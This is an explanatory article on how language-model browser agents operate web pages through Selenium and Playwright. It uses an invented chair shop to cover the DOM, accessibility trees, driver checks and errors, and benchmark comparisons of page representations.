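# Language-model agents that operate web pages through Selenium and Playwright, and what limits their reliability

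## Browser agents and the pages they act on

A browser agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it read web pages and act on them. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as filling in a form or finding a product. The model receives some version of the current page and picks an action, usually clicking or typing. A browser driver, which is an automation library such as Selenium or Playwright, carries out the action, and the model receives the page again. This repeats until the task is done or the agent gives up. Programmers were using Selenium and Playwright to test websites long before language models could use them. The agent program, which papers call a scaffold or a harness, connects the model to the driver. It prepares the model's input, turns the model's replies into driver commands, keeps the history and decides when to stop.

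Browser agents are now consumer products. Google launched one in Chrome, called auto browse, in January 2026, at first as a preview for US subscribers to its two most expensive plans, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026). In December it extended the feature to a cheaper plan in the US and India. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, cites an example from Jacob Bank, a Google vice president, who used it to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter.

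### What a browser holds when a page is open

Take an invented shop that sells office furniture. The agent's task is to filter the office chairs to those under 200 euros, sort them by rating, and put the top one in the basket. A page arrives from the shop's server as HTML, a text format in which tags mark out headings, links, input fields and the rest. Part of the chair page might read:

```html
<label for="max">Maximum price (€)</label>
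<input id="max" type="text">
<label for="sort">Sort by</label>
<select id="sort">
  <option>Relevance</option>
  <option>Rating</option>
</select>
<ul id="results">
  <li>Oslo chair, €249, 4.6 stars <button>Add to basket</button></li>
  <li>Turin chair, €179, 4.2 stars <button>Add to basket</button></li>
</ul>
```

The browser parses this text into a tree of objects in memory, called the Document Object Model (DOM). Here the list is one node, the two chairs are its children, and each chair has a piece of text and a button as its own children. The browser draws the page from this tree, applying styles, which are rules that set each element's colour, size, position and visibility. Because styles are separate from structure, an element can be in the DOM but hidden on the screen or covered by another element.

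Scripts can change the tree at any time after the page has loaded. A script attaches a function to a node, and the browser runs that function when a certain event, such as a click, occurs there. *Document Object Model (DOM)*, part of Mozilla's MDN reference for web developers, has an example in which one button adds a box to the page and a second button removes it. In the chair shop, typing a new maximum price might trigger a script that requests matching chairs from the server, deletes the Oslo chair and adds three others. A click would then act on the updated DOM, which no longer contains the Oslo chair, even though the HTML that first came from the server still lists it.

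Sorting is a subtler case because it can change which chair "the first chair" refers to without replacing any elements. MDN's *DOM scripting introduction* points out that appending a node already in the tree moves it instead of copying it, so a script can sort the chairs by re-appending the existing nodes in a new order.

From the DOM the browser derives another, shorter tree, the accessibility tree, which it makes for screen readers and similar aids. Each object in it has a role (what kind of thing it is), a name, sometimes a description, and a state, such as checked or collapsed, as MDN's *Accessibility tree* sets out. In the example that the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives, a button with the text "Post Comment" becomes an entry with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable". The chair page would come out roughly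 like this:

```
[12] textbox "Maximum price (€)"
[14] combobox "Sort by", value "Relevance"
list
  listitem
    text "Oslo chair, €249, 4.6 stars"
    [22] button "Add to basket"
  listitem
    text "Turin chair, €179, 4.2 stars"
    [25] button "Add to basket"
```

The numbers are element references, which the agent program adds to give the model a short way to name its target. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of test websites for agents, uses the same kind of reference. Where the page text contains "[1582] Add to Cart", the model can reply "click [1582]". The two buttons in the chair shop have the same role and name, so only their place in the tree shows which chair each one belongs to.

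Real pages are far bigger than this fragment. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1,135 elements per page in its collection of real websites. Much of this is markup wrapped around the content. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows one text field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines in the accessibility tree.

### Scripts written in advance and agents that look first

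A programmer could automate the chair order without a language model. They would inspect the page's DOM and write a selector for each element they need. A selector is an expression that finds an element by its tag, attributes, text or position. The selectors here are `#max` for the input field, `#sort` for the sorting menu, and `#results li:first-child button` for the first chair's button. The script types 200 into the field, picks "Rating" in the menu and clicks the button. It is fast, costs almost nothing to run, and issues the same commands every time.

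The script also depends on the page keeping the form it had when the programmer inspected it. If the shop renames `max` to `price-max`, the script can't find the element and stops with a visible error. If the shop instead starts placing a sponsored chair at the top of the list, the last selector still matches a button, so the script puts the wrong chair in the basket and finishes without reporting an error. A programmer can guard against both changes, but only by anticipating them.

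An agent gets no selectors in advance. The model receives the current page and chooses the next action from it. After the renaming, the accessibility tree still contains a text box named "Maximum price (€)", and the model can read a "Sponsored" label on the first chair and act on that information. The drawbacks are that every action needs a call to the model, two runs of the same task may differ, and the agent makes some errors that a fixed script would be unlikely to make. For example, *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tried to act on element references that the model had made up and that matched nothing in the DOM.

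The same driver can execute a programmer's script or a model's actions. In experiments by Enomoto and colleagues, the model writes each action as a short string such as `fill('12', 'hello')`, and Playwright executes it.

### One turn of the loop

The agent begins on the chair page. The agent program takes a snapshot through the driver, writes it out as text and sends it to the model along with the task. The model typically returns a sentence or two of reasoning and then one action, here `fill('12', '200')`. The agent program parses the reply and looks up element 12, and the driver types 200 into it. The shop's own script then fetches the matching chairs and rebuilds the list. The agent program takes a second snapshot, and the next turn begins.

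If the second snapshot is taken too early, it still contains the Oslo chair at 249 euros, and the model may conclude that the filter does not work. If it is taken after the page updates, the sensible next action is to choose "Rating" in the sorting menu. The model then has to click the button beside the first chair, using a reference from the newest snapshot because the old reference numbers may no longer match the page. It should end the task only after another observation confirms that the basket holds that chair.

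Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions when part of the situation stays out of view. In the version that Enomoto and colleagues use, $I$ is the instruction that contains the task, $s_t$ is the state of the site and browser at step $t$, $o_t$ is the observation that the model receives, and $a_t$ is the action. The model acts as a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability:

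$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid I,\ o_t,\ (o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_{t-1},a_{t-1}))$$

The pairs at the end are the history. The action then changes the state, and the new state yields a new observation:

$$s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$$

The loop stops when the model issues a terminating action or reaches the step limit, which is 15 in these experiments. A reward function $R$ then scores the outcome. For the chair order, $o_0$ is the page text above, $a_0$ is `fill('12', '200')`, $s_1$ is the shop after the filter has run, and $o_1$ is the new page text.

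"Partially observable" means that the observation $o_t$ can leave out parts of the state $s_t$, such as the shop's stock records, the chairs on page two of the results or any script that is waiting to run. Deng and colleagues give the practical reason for modelling websites this way: modern sites generate different content in response to what the user does, so an agent cannot know a site fully before using it. The function $\Omega$ is partly a design decision, because the same state of the same shop gives different observations depending on whether a team passes the model HTML, the accessibility tree or a screenshot.

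Papers define the transition function $P$ and the reward $R$ differently. Zhou and colleagues make transitions deterministic, which suits test sites that they host themselves and can reset. *AMBER* (2026), a work on training agents for long tasks, uses a probability distribution over next states. This is a better fit for a live shop, where another customer may buy the last chair between two steps. Enomoto and colleagues compute the reward from the final step, while Zhou and colleagues define it over the whole sequence of actions and states, which lets a judge object if the agent bought the right chair by doing something it should not have done.

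The formula includes the complete history, but agent programs often trim it because pages are long. WebFovea (Han, 2026) works from screenshots and sends the model the text of all its earlier thoughts and actions, but only the five most recent images.

### From World of Bits to the agents of 2026

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, the sites to run them on, and a rule for deciding whether each task is done. The success rate is the share of tasks that a judge (a person, a script or another model) counts as complete within a stated step limit.

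This line of research goes back to *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a platform on which agents did web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. The agents learned from human demonstrations and from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes how this learning stalls on tasks like booking a flight, where one mistake can spoil the whole sequence and the agent seldom reaches a reward to learn from. Language models offered a better starting point because they already have some knowledge of what a "Sort by" menu is for. In 2023 Deng and colleagues collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and tested GPT-4 on recorded pages, after a smaller model had narrowed each page to ten candidate elements. GPT-4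 got between 26 and 36 percent of single steps right, depending on how unfamiliar the sites were, and completed 2 percent of whole tasks. WebArena followed a month later with working, self-hosted sites, on which the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41 percent of 812 tasks and people completed 78.24 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent deliberately returned to the 2017 project. Its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", and Casey Chu of its development team estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of something like 100,000. By November 2026 the best agents tested in *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) completed 62.3 percent of 300 new tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, a different and broader set than WebArena's.

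### The parts that can fail

A success rate counts failures without sorting them by cause. The chair order can go wrong in at least six places:

- The site. A cookie banner covers the filter, or the shop demands proof that the visitor is human.
- The browser driver. It sends a click that has no effect on the page, and reports no error.
- The page representation, meaning the form in which the page reaches the model. A screenshot leaves out the chairs below the visible area. An accessibility tree may lack the ratings if the shop draws its stars as unlabelled pictures.
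- Grounding, the step from an intended action to an operation on the right element. The model means to buy the Turin chair and names the button of the Oslo chair.
- Planning. The model sorts first and filters second, the shop resets the order when the filter changes, and the model never sorts again. Or it treats "under 200" as "up to 200" and accepts a chair at exactly 200 euros.
- Checking. The model declares the task finished after its last click, although the shop was waiting for a choice of colour and the basket is empty.

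The agent program connects these parts, and its faults can look like theirs. In an early version of WebFovea, the service that ran the model shrank each screenshot before the model received it, but the agent program treated the model's coordinates as positions in the full-size image. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the top left corner, which made the model appear inaccurate. Han ran a test using an artificial image with six markers at known positions and found that the model was accurate to within a few pixels and that the fault was in the coordinate conversion.

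A common claim is that the model's reasoning, rather than the automation tooling, is what usually holds browser agents back. Vardanyan, who founded a company that runs such an agent, asserts nearly the opposite, that models already reason well enough and the design of the system around them decides whether they succeed. Part of the disagreement is over what "reasoning" means. It can mean only planning, which is choosing intermediate goals and their order, or it can mean everything the model does, including reading the page, specifying the element to act on and judging whether the task is complete. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses something closer to the broader sense when it describes the usual architecture, in which a "reasoning core" interprets both the instructions and the page content.

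Han uses "reasoning" in a much narrower sense. In one WebFovea run, the model invented a whole session in a single reply, including the website's responses, and the agent submitted an answer at the first step without having seen the data. Han classifies this as a parsing failure rather than a reasoning failure, and fixed it by changing the agent program to keep only the first action of each reply. Someone using the wide sense would call it a failure of the model. The choice of the wrong button in the chair shop can also be classified either way. The plan was sound, so the model reasoned correctly in the narrow sense but badly in the wide one. If the page representation had dropped the list structure, leaving two identical buttons with nothing to connect either of them to a chair, much of the error would be due to the representation.

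## How Selenium and Playwright carry out an action

Suppose the model in the chair shop example selects the Turin chair and outputs `click('25')`. The agent program must then get the browser to click the button it numbered 25. Selenium and Playwright do this differently, and the differences matter most when something on the page is in the way.

### Selenium's requests and replies

Programs can call Selenium from Python, Java or another language. Selenium sends commands to a small separate program made for the particular browser, such as ChromeDriver for Chrome, and that program operates the browser. The commands follow *WebDriver* (2018), a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) derived from Selenium.

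Each command is one HTTP request, the kind of message that a browser sends to fetch a page, and it gets one response. A click usually takes two commands, one to find the element and one to click it. With the identifiers shortened, they look like this:

```
POST /session/7f3a/element
     {"using": "css selector", "value": "#results li:nth-child(2) button"}
  →  an ID for the matching element, here 91

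POST /session/7f3a/element/91/click
  →  {"value": null}
```

Between the second request and its response, the standard prescribes roughly these steps:

1. Look up element 91, and return an error if it is no longer in the document.
2. Scroll it into view. If that fails, return "element not interactable".
3. Find the centre of its visible part. If some other element lies on top at that point, return "element click intercepted".
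4. Move a virtual mouse to the centre, press the button and release it.
5. Let the browser process the resulting events. If the click has started to load a new page, wait for that to finish.
6. Return success, with `null` as the data.

Step 5 is imprecise because a click may not lead to a new page, and ChromeDriver can't tell in advance how long to wait for one to start loading. The W3C notes that some implementations may have unavoidable race conditions here, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first.

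Under the standard, the browser also sets the property `navigator.webdriver` to true while a program controls it. Any script on the page can read that property, so a shop that wants to turn away automated visitors can use it as an easy first test.

In this version of the protocol, a program can detect changes on the page only by sending requests. After the agent sets the price filter, for example, it has to keep requesting the list to find out whether the list has changed. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2024), a working draft, describes a newer, bidirectional protocol that removes this restriction. The program and the browser keep open a WebSocket, a connection on which either side can send a message at any time, so the browser can send events as they occur. An agent program could use these events to wait for the shop's response to the filter request instead of guessing how long it will take. Several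 commands can run at once and finish out of order, so each carries a number that the response repeats.

Selenium's developers are moving their whole implementation to the new protocol while trying to keep old scripts working, according to Selenium's *WebDriver BiDi*. Until they finish, Selenium offers some of the same functions through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which Chrome's developer tools use to inspect and control a page.

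### Playwright's connection

Playwright normally controls Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers through CDP, which works at a lower level than WebDriver. CDP has commands for pressing the mouse at given coordinates, but none for clicking an element only if nothing covers it. Playwright therefore has to locate the element itself and run its own checks to decide whether to click.

The same protocol lets Playwright attach to a browser that is already open. Playwright's *Configuration*, which covers the version made for language models, has an option for the browser's address. Firefox and WebKit, Safari's engine, need other connections. The release notes in *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.76* list support for Firefox over WebDriver BiDi, so Selenium and Playwright now overlap somewhat in the protocols they use.

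### Selectors and locators

WebDriver accepts five kinds of selector. CSS selectors such as `#max` use the notation web designers use to style elements. XPath expressions describe a path through the DOM and can also match on text. The other three match a tag name, the full text of a link, or part of that text. If several elements match, the command for finding a single element returns the first one in document order. A selector that specifies only a button reading "Add to basket" therefore returns the Oslo chair's button, with no warning that there is a second.

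Playwright usually identifies an element with a locator, a stored description that it applies to the page when it acts. A programmer can write one using the element's role and name, as in `getByRole('button', { name: 'Add to basket' })`, which are the same properties that the model sees in the accessibility tree. Before a click, Playwright requires the locator to match exactly one element. With both chairs on the page, this one matches two, so Playwright raises an error instead of clicking. An agent can recover from that error much more easily than from an order for the wrong chair. A narrower locator avoids the error by selecting the list item that contains "Turin" and then the button inside it.

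Unlike a Playwright locator, a WebDriver element ID refers to one particular node in the DOM. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* gives the example of a sign-up page that shows a disabled "Sign Up" button while it checks that a user name is available, then replaces it with a different, enabled button. A Playwright click succeeds whether the program issues it before or after the replacement, because the locator matches the new button too. An ID that Selenium obtained for the old button would no longer work after the replacement.

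This flexibility has a drawback when the description includes position. Suppose the agent program holds an ID for the first chair's button, and the shop then sorts the list by moving the existing nodes. The ID still refers to the same chair's button, while a locator for "the button in the first list item" finds the button of whichever chair is now first. If the shop rebuilds the list instead, the ID fails with an error and the locator still finds the new first chair's button. Which behaviour is right depends on whether the task called for that particular chair or for the top of the list. Selenium's *Understanding Common Errors* similarly warns that when code automatically looks up a lost element again, the old selector may match a different element.

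### Checks before a click, and waiting

Once a locator has matched one element, Playwright makes four checks before clicking it:

- Visible. The element takes up some area and no style sets it to hidden. A fully transparent element still passes.
- Stable. Its position and size have stayed the same for at least two consecutive animation frames, so a menu that is still sliding open fails.
- Receiving events. At the point where the click will land, no other element would take it.
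- Enabled. The element isn't a button, menu, input field or text area with the `disabled` property.

Playwright repeats these checks until all of them pass or the time limit runs out. Other actions require fewer checks. Typing into a field with `fill` requires the field to be visible, enabled and editable, but Playwright does not check whether something covers it. Pressing a key requires none of the checks.

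WebDriver's click command, too, checks whether another element covers the target, but it checks only once and immediately returns an error if one does. The standard has no stability check. Selenium leaves most waiting to the programmer, and its *Waiting Strategies* calls getting the timing right perhaps the most common challenge in browser automation. By default, Selenium waits after a navigation until the browser reports that the page has fully loaded. This wait covers the resources listed in the page's HTML, but scripts often add or change elements afterwards.

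Selenium offers two remedies, implicit and explicit waits. An implicit wait is set once for the whole session. If a search for an element finds nothing, ChromeDriver repeats the search until something matches or the time runs out. An explicit wait applies at one point in the program and can test for any condition. According to Selenium's documentation, it halts the program and checks the condition at intervals until the condition holds or the wait times out. The programming tutorial site Baeldung notes that an implicit wait that runs out ends in an element-not-found error, while an explicit one ends in a timeout error.

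The price filter shows why an implicit wait is often not enough. After the agent types 200, the old list stays on the page until the server replies. A search for the first chair's button succeeds at once and returns the Oslo chair, so the implicit wait never comes into play. A programmer who knows that the Oslo chair costs more than 200 euros could write an explicit wait for its disappearance:

```python
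WebDriverWait(driver, 10).until(
    EC.invisibility_of_element_located(
        (By.XPATH, "//li[contains(., 'Oslo chair')]")))
```

Playwright's pre-click checks would not help here either, because the Oslo button is visible, stable, uncovered and enabled until the script deletes it.

Waiting for a page to update is harder for a browser agent than for a script. A script's author knows in advance that a step will filter a shop's list to show only chairs, and can write a condition that waits for the new list. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so nobody has written that condition, and agent programs tend to use general rules instead. Playwright's server for language models, for example, waits 500 milliseconds by default after each action for its effects to settle. If the shop takes longer to update, the model may still see the old list.

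### What the errors report

Selenium lists 28 errors that the WebDriver standard defines. Four of them account for much of what an agent is likely to run into while clicking around a shop:

| Error | What the driver found | Possible causes in the chair shop |
|---|---|---|
| Element not found | Nothing matches the selector | The shop renamed the field; the list has not loaded yet; an earlier click failed and the browser is on the wrong page |
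| Stale element | An element found earlier is no longer where the driver expects it in the DOM | The filter rebuilt the list; the page reloaded |
| Click intercepted | Another element would receive the click | A cookie banner; a header that stays in place while the page scrolls; a menu still in motion |
| Timeout | A condition did not become true in time | A slow server; a condition that can never become true |

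The middle column is exact, but the right-hand one is guesswork. The same "Element not found" error can call for a new selector, a longer wait or going back a step, depending on which of the three causes is behind it. Playwright's error types are even less specific, because any failed check ends in a `TimeoutError`, whether the button was hidden, covered, moving or disabled. The error's text may narrow down the cause, provided that the agent program passes it on to the model.

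Time limits also determine how much time an agent can lose to a mistake. By default, Selenium allows 300 seconds for a page to load. Playwright's server for language models allows 60 seconds for a page to load and 5 seconds for an action. These shorter limits suit an agent better because the model can sooner look at the page again and try something else.

### A cookie banner over the "Sort" button

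Suppose the shop replaces its sorting menu with a button labelled "Sort", and a cookie banner covers that button on a first visit. The model receives the accessibility tree, which still lists the button, and outputs a command to click it.

With Selenium, the response arrives at once and has this form:

```json
{"value": {
  "error": "element click intercepted",
  "message": "(wording chosen by the driver)",
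  "stacktrace": "..."
}}
```

The standard lets whoever builds the driver choose the error message, which may include the HTML tag of the element on top. Playwright keeps trying to click until it reaches its time limit, then raises a `TimeoutError`. If the banner disappears after three seconds, Playwright's click succeeds and the model receives no error, whereas the Selenium agent has to handle one.

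Selenium and Playwright detect obstructions using rectangles and the order in which the browser paints them, so they cannot distinguish a cookie consent banner from an advertisement or a warning that the shop is about to close. The model has to work out from the page and the task whether the user would rather accept or refuse tracking, and which button does which. If the agent gives up at this point, the tooling has still worked correctly, because it detected the obstruction and prevented a misdirected click.

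An agent program can also override the check, with worse results. Playwright's `force` option skips the test for covering elements, so the mouse press lands at the coordinates of the "Sort" button and the banner receives it. If the banner's "Accept all" button is there, the agent has agreed to tracking on the user's behalf, and Playwright reports a successful click. The `dispatchEvent` method makes no checks and sends the event directly to the "Sort" button underneath. This may well sort the chairs, though a human visitor could not have clicked the button while the banner covered it.

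The banner's effect also depends on how the shop built the control. For the original drop-down menu, Playwright's `selectOption` can choose "Rating" behind the banner because it checks only that the menu is visible and enabled. WebDriver checks whether the menu is covered and returns an "element click intercepted" error. An agent using Playwright could therefore type a maximum price and choose a sort order while the banner is up, and get its first error only when it tries to click "Add to basket".

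### A delivered click and its effect

The `null` that WebDriver returns after a click means only that the steps ran without an error. Under the 2018 standard, a click can return success even when it could not have worked. If an option in a drop-down menu is disabled, for example, the prescribed steps send the mouse events, skip the selection and return success. For ordinary buttons, Selenium's guide describes a check that the element is enabled, but the standard's click steps don't include one. A driver that follows those steps exactly can click a greyed-out "Add to basket" button and return success.

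Playwright waits for a disabled button to become enabled, but it recognises a disabled button only by the `disabled` property on four kinds of form control. If a shop builds its button from a generic `div` and greys it out with a style, Playwright treats it as enabled.

A click on a working button can fail to have its intended effect. When an agent tries to add a chair to a shop's basket, the page's script may not yet have attached its function to the button, the server may report that the chair has just sold out, or the click may open a panel that asks for a colour. In each case, the driver returns the same response as it does when the chair is added. Opening a page presents the same problem because a browser can successfully load an error page. According to the release notes in *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.78*, Playwright's navigation tool for models now reports the status code when a server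 returns an unsuccessful response.

Test programmers close the gap by stating what should happen next. After the click, they add an explicit wait in Selenium, or an assertion in Playwright that retries until it holds, to check for a condition such as the basket showing one item. The driver can test this condition reliably once someone has supplied it. In a browser agent, the model has to supply the condition or judge from the next snapshot whether the basket looks right, so much of the job of detecting failures moves from the programmer to the model.

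### Playwright's tools for language models

A team building an agent can write its own code to connect the model to the driver, or use one of two ready-made connections that come with Playwright. The first is Playwright MCP, a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a language model. By Playwright's count, the server has more than 70 tools, including `browser_click`, `browser_type` and `browser_wait_for`, which waits for a piece of text or a length of time. The model calls a tool with an element reference, as in `browser_click { target: "e25" }`, and the server carries out the action in the browser.

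The model gets its references from snapshots of the accessibility tree. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, most tools return a new snapshot after every action, so the model receives the result of a click without a separate request. References are valid only until the page changes, and using an old one returns the error "Ref e25 not found in the current page snapshot. Try capturing new snapshot." This is more helpful than a bare stale-element error because it includes the remedy. On a large page, the model can request part of the tree or use `browser_find` to get only the lines around a given text.

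The second connection is a command-line tool, `playwright-cli`, meant for coding agents, which already work by typing commands into a terminal. It saves the snapshot to a file and returns a link:

```
$ playwright-cli click e25
### Page
- Page URL: https://chairs.example/office
- Page Title: Office chairs
### Snapshot
- [Snapshot](.playwright-cli/page-2026-12-05T10-14-07-212Z.yml)
```

To see the page, the agent opens the file, or searches it for "basket" and reads a few lines. Playwright's *Coding agents* recommends this tool when the model's input must also hold a large body of code, because page trees and tool descriptions would take up space there. It recommends the MCP server for long or exploratory work in which the model reasons repeatedly about the structure of a page.

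The saving may be smaller than this advice suggests. In *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?*, Checkly, a monitoring company that works closely with Playwright, gave the coding agent Claude Code the same shopping task through each connection and ran it three times. The sessions ended at 48,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with the MCP server and 45,000 to 48,000 with the command-line tool. One short task on a demonstration shop is weak evidence, but Checkly explains the similarity by saying that the MCP server, like the command-line tool, now saves its snapshots to disk and returns a link. This contradicts Playwright's documentation, so a team should check what its installed version returns. If the response contains only a link, a model that doesn't follow it will choose its next action without seeing the result of the last one.

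Files on disk do make one check cheap. Playwright's *Snapshots* page for the command-line tool shows how to save the tree before and after a click and compare the two:

```
playwright-cli --raw snapshot > before.yml
playwright-cli click e25
playwright-cli --raw snapshot > after.yml
diff before.yml after.yml
```

If the tree is the same before and after the click, the click probably did nothing, or the shop has not responded yet. If the tree has changed, the model still has to read the difference, because it could come from a rotating advertisement rather than an item added to the basket.

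## What the model is shown of a page

Playwright's snapshots are accessibility trees, but an agent program can also send the model the page's HTML, a screenshot or a combination of these. According to Han, Claude computer use, Gemini computer use and UI-TARS work from screenshots and click at pixel coordinates, while Browser Use, Agent-E and SeeAct work from elements that the agent program extracts from the page. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktops and phones as well as browsers, uses only screenshots in its main results, because every application has a screen image but many lack a clean description of their controls.

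### One corner of the chair page in three forms

Take the cookie banner over the "Sort" button again, and suppose that the shop draws its star ratings as pictures. The HTML might read:

```html
<div style="position:fixed; top:0; z-index:50">
  We use cookies. <button>Accept all</button> <button>Refuse</button>
</div>
<button>Sort</button>
<ul id="results">
  <li>Turin chair, €179 <img src="stars-4-2.png">
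    <p style="display:none">Sold out</p>
    <button>Add to basket</button></li>
  <li>Bergen chair, €189 <img src="stars-4-8.png">
    <button>Add to basket</button></li>
</ul>
```

The accessibility tree for the same elements would be roughly:

```
text "We use cookies."
[31] button "Accept all"
[32] button "Refuse"
[33] button "Sort"
list
  listitem
    text "Turin chair, €179"
    image
    [36] button "Add to basket"
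  listitem
    text "Bergen chair, €189"
    image
    [39] button "Add to basket"
```

A marked screenshot is a picture of the visible part of the page on which the agent program has drawn a number at each clickable element. In outline:

```
+--------------------------------------------------+
| We use cookies.    [1 Accept all]    [2 Refuse]  |
+--------------------------------------------------+
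|                                                  |
|  Turin chair, €179   ★★★★☆   [3 Add to basket]   |
|                                                  |
+--------------------------------------------------+
```

| | HTML | Accessibility tree | Marked screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Only as style rules, if the program includes them | Lost, unless the program adds coordinates | Kept |
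| Stacking order | As `z-index` values, if included | Lost | Kept |
| Hidden elements | Kept, sometimes with no sign that they are hidden | Mostly left out | Left out |
| Images | File name and any text description | Text description only | Kept |
| Content below the visible area | Kept | Kept | Lost until the agent scrolls |

The tree doesn't show that the banner covers the "Sort" button. Vardanyan warns that an agent working from such a tree may click background elements while a dialog is open. Playwright's server can add each element's position and size to the tree, which restores some of the layout but doesn't show which of two overlapping elements is on top.

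The tree is also missing the ratings, because the shop gave its star pictures no text description. A model reading the HTML could at least guess from the file name that the Bergen chair scores 4.8. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) addresses this by copying an unnamed image's address into its entry in the tree.

The "Sold out" notice is an example of the opposite problem. The tree omits it because accessibility snapshots leave out content that a page hides with `display: none` or `aria-hidden`, according to the testing tool Vitest's *aria snapshots*. The HTML contains it, and a model that overlooks the style may conclude that the Turin chair is unavailable. If the shop keeps that style in a separate file, the model can't tell from the HTML alone that the notice is hidden. Some agent programs therefore add this information to the HTML. In an example from *TimeWarp* (2026), displayed elements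 carry an extra `visible` attribute.

Neither HTML nor the tree helps when a script draws a page's content as pixels inside a single element, called a canvas. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as examples. For such pages, Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends taking screenshots and clicking at coordinates.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent with the full tree can consider the Bergen chair's button at once, whereas one that works from screenshots may have to scroll and look again. The numbered labels can also make a screenshot harder to interpret. Vardanyan found that on a calendar with day cells 24 pixels wide, the labels overlapped until the picture was effectively unreadable. And because the labels come from the DOM, a program that labels every button without checking whether something covers it will print a number for "Sort" on top of the cookie banner.

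### The same tasks with different page representations

Most teams choose a short representation because they believe irrelevant markup distracts the model. Enomoto and colleagues tested this in *Read More, Think More* with 330 tasks from WorkArena L1, ten variants of each of 33 types. The benchmark consists of office chores, such as filtering lists and ordering equipment, on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for companies' internal services. Every run used element references and Playwright. The researchers varied the page representation, the model and the thinking budget, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers.

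With GPT-5.1, the input averaged 6,720 tokens per step for the tree and 56,653 for HTML, which included layout information from the page's styles. These are the success rates, in percent, for ten of the fifteen configurations:

| Model (thinking budget) | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
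| Gemini 2.5 Flash (16,384 tokens) | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (128 tokens) | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7 | 32.1 | no image input |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (thinking version) | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7 | 38.8 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | no image input |

Showing models HTML instead of the accessibility tree raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 17.5 points and lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 18.8. More thinking increased the benefit of HTML for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Enomoto and colleagues conclude that more capable models should get HTML and less capable ones the accessibility tree. They used proprietary models to represent the more capable group.

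"Capable" here seems to mean able to cope with very long input, and a model's score on short pages is a poor guide to that. Gpt-oss-20b and Gemini with the large budget scored 46.4 and 45.5 percent on the tree, but were 29 points apart on HTML. Gemini with the small budget did much worse than either on the tree and still gained from HTML. A team would have to test its own model, particularly since newer models may respond differently to HTML.

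The comparison also mixes representation with format. The tree was indented text and the HTML had tags, so the models might simply have preferred tags. To check, the experimenters ran four configurations with both representations in both formats. HTML still helped the stronger models and hurt the weaker ones, but part of the headline gain came from the notation. With tags on both sides, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML was 13.3 points instead of 17.5. With indentation on both sides, Gemini's gain shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7, and the loss for gpt-oss-20b grew to more than 31.

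### Where HTML helped, and why

The gains were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Enomoto and colleagues report how much each kind contributed to the change in the overall score, and the task counts here are calculated from those figures. With HTML, GPT-5.1 (high) completed a net 29 more of the 60 list-filtering tasks, 22 more of the 60 sorting tasks and 10 more of the 40 chart-reading tasks, but about 6 fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks. Claude's gain came almost entirely from filtering, where it completed 39 more tasks. The biggest loss for gpt-oss-20b (high) was in ordering from a service catalogue, where it completed 37 fewer of 90 tasks. The breakdown for two Qwen models can't be right. For one of them, it shows a loss of 33.6 points from catalogue orders, which make up only 27 percent of the benchmark.

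To find out why, the experimenters counted the actions that made Playwright raise an error and sorted them by the wording of the message. They used three groups:

- Format errors, in which the model gave `click`, `scroll` or `select_option` an invalid argument.
- Availability errors. The element did not exist, was hidden or disabled, did not accept that kind of action, or lacked the requested option.
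- Execution errors, in which another element intercepted the click or the web address was invalid.

The error counts exclude network failures and timeouts in which the action was correctly formed. With HTML, total errors fell for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but rose for gpt-oss-20b, largely because of references to elements that did not exist. Such references also increased sharply for Gemini with the small thinking budget, but not with the large one, so extra thinking seems to protect against invented references in long input.

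Intercepted clicks fell for every model the experimenters examined, most of all for the stronger ones. The HTML included `z-index` values, which determine which of several overlapping elements is on top, and the experimenters suspect that the models used them to avoid covered buttons. They did not test this by removing the values. The drop for gpt-oss-20b could have another explanation, since an action whose target does not exist fails before it can be intercepted. The count also misses an important kind of mistake, which is clicking a working button for the wrong item. If the task calls for the Turin chair, clicking the Oslo chair's button raises no error.

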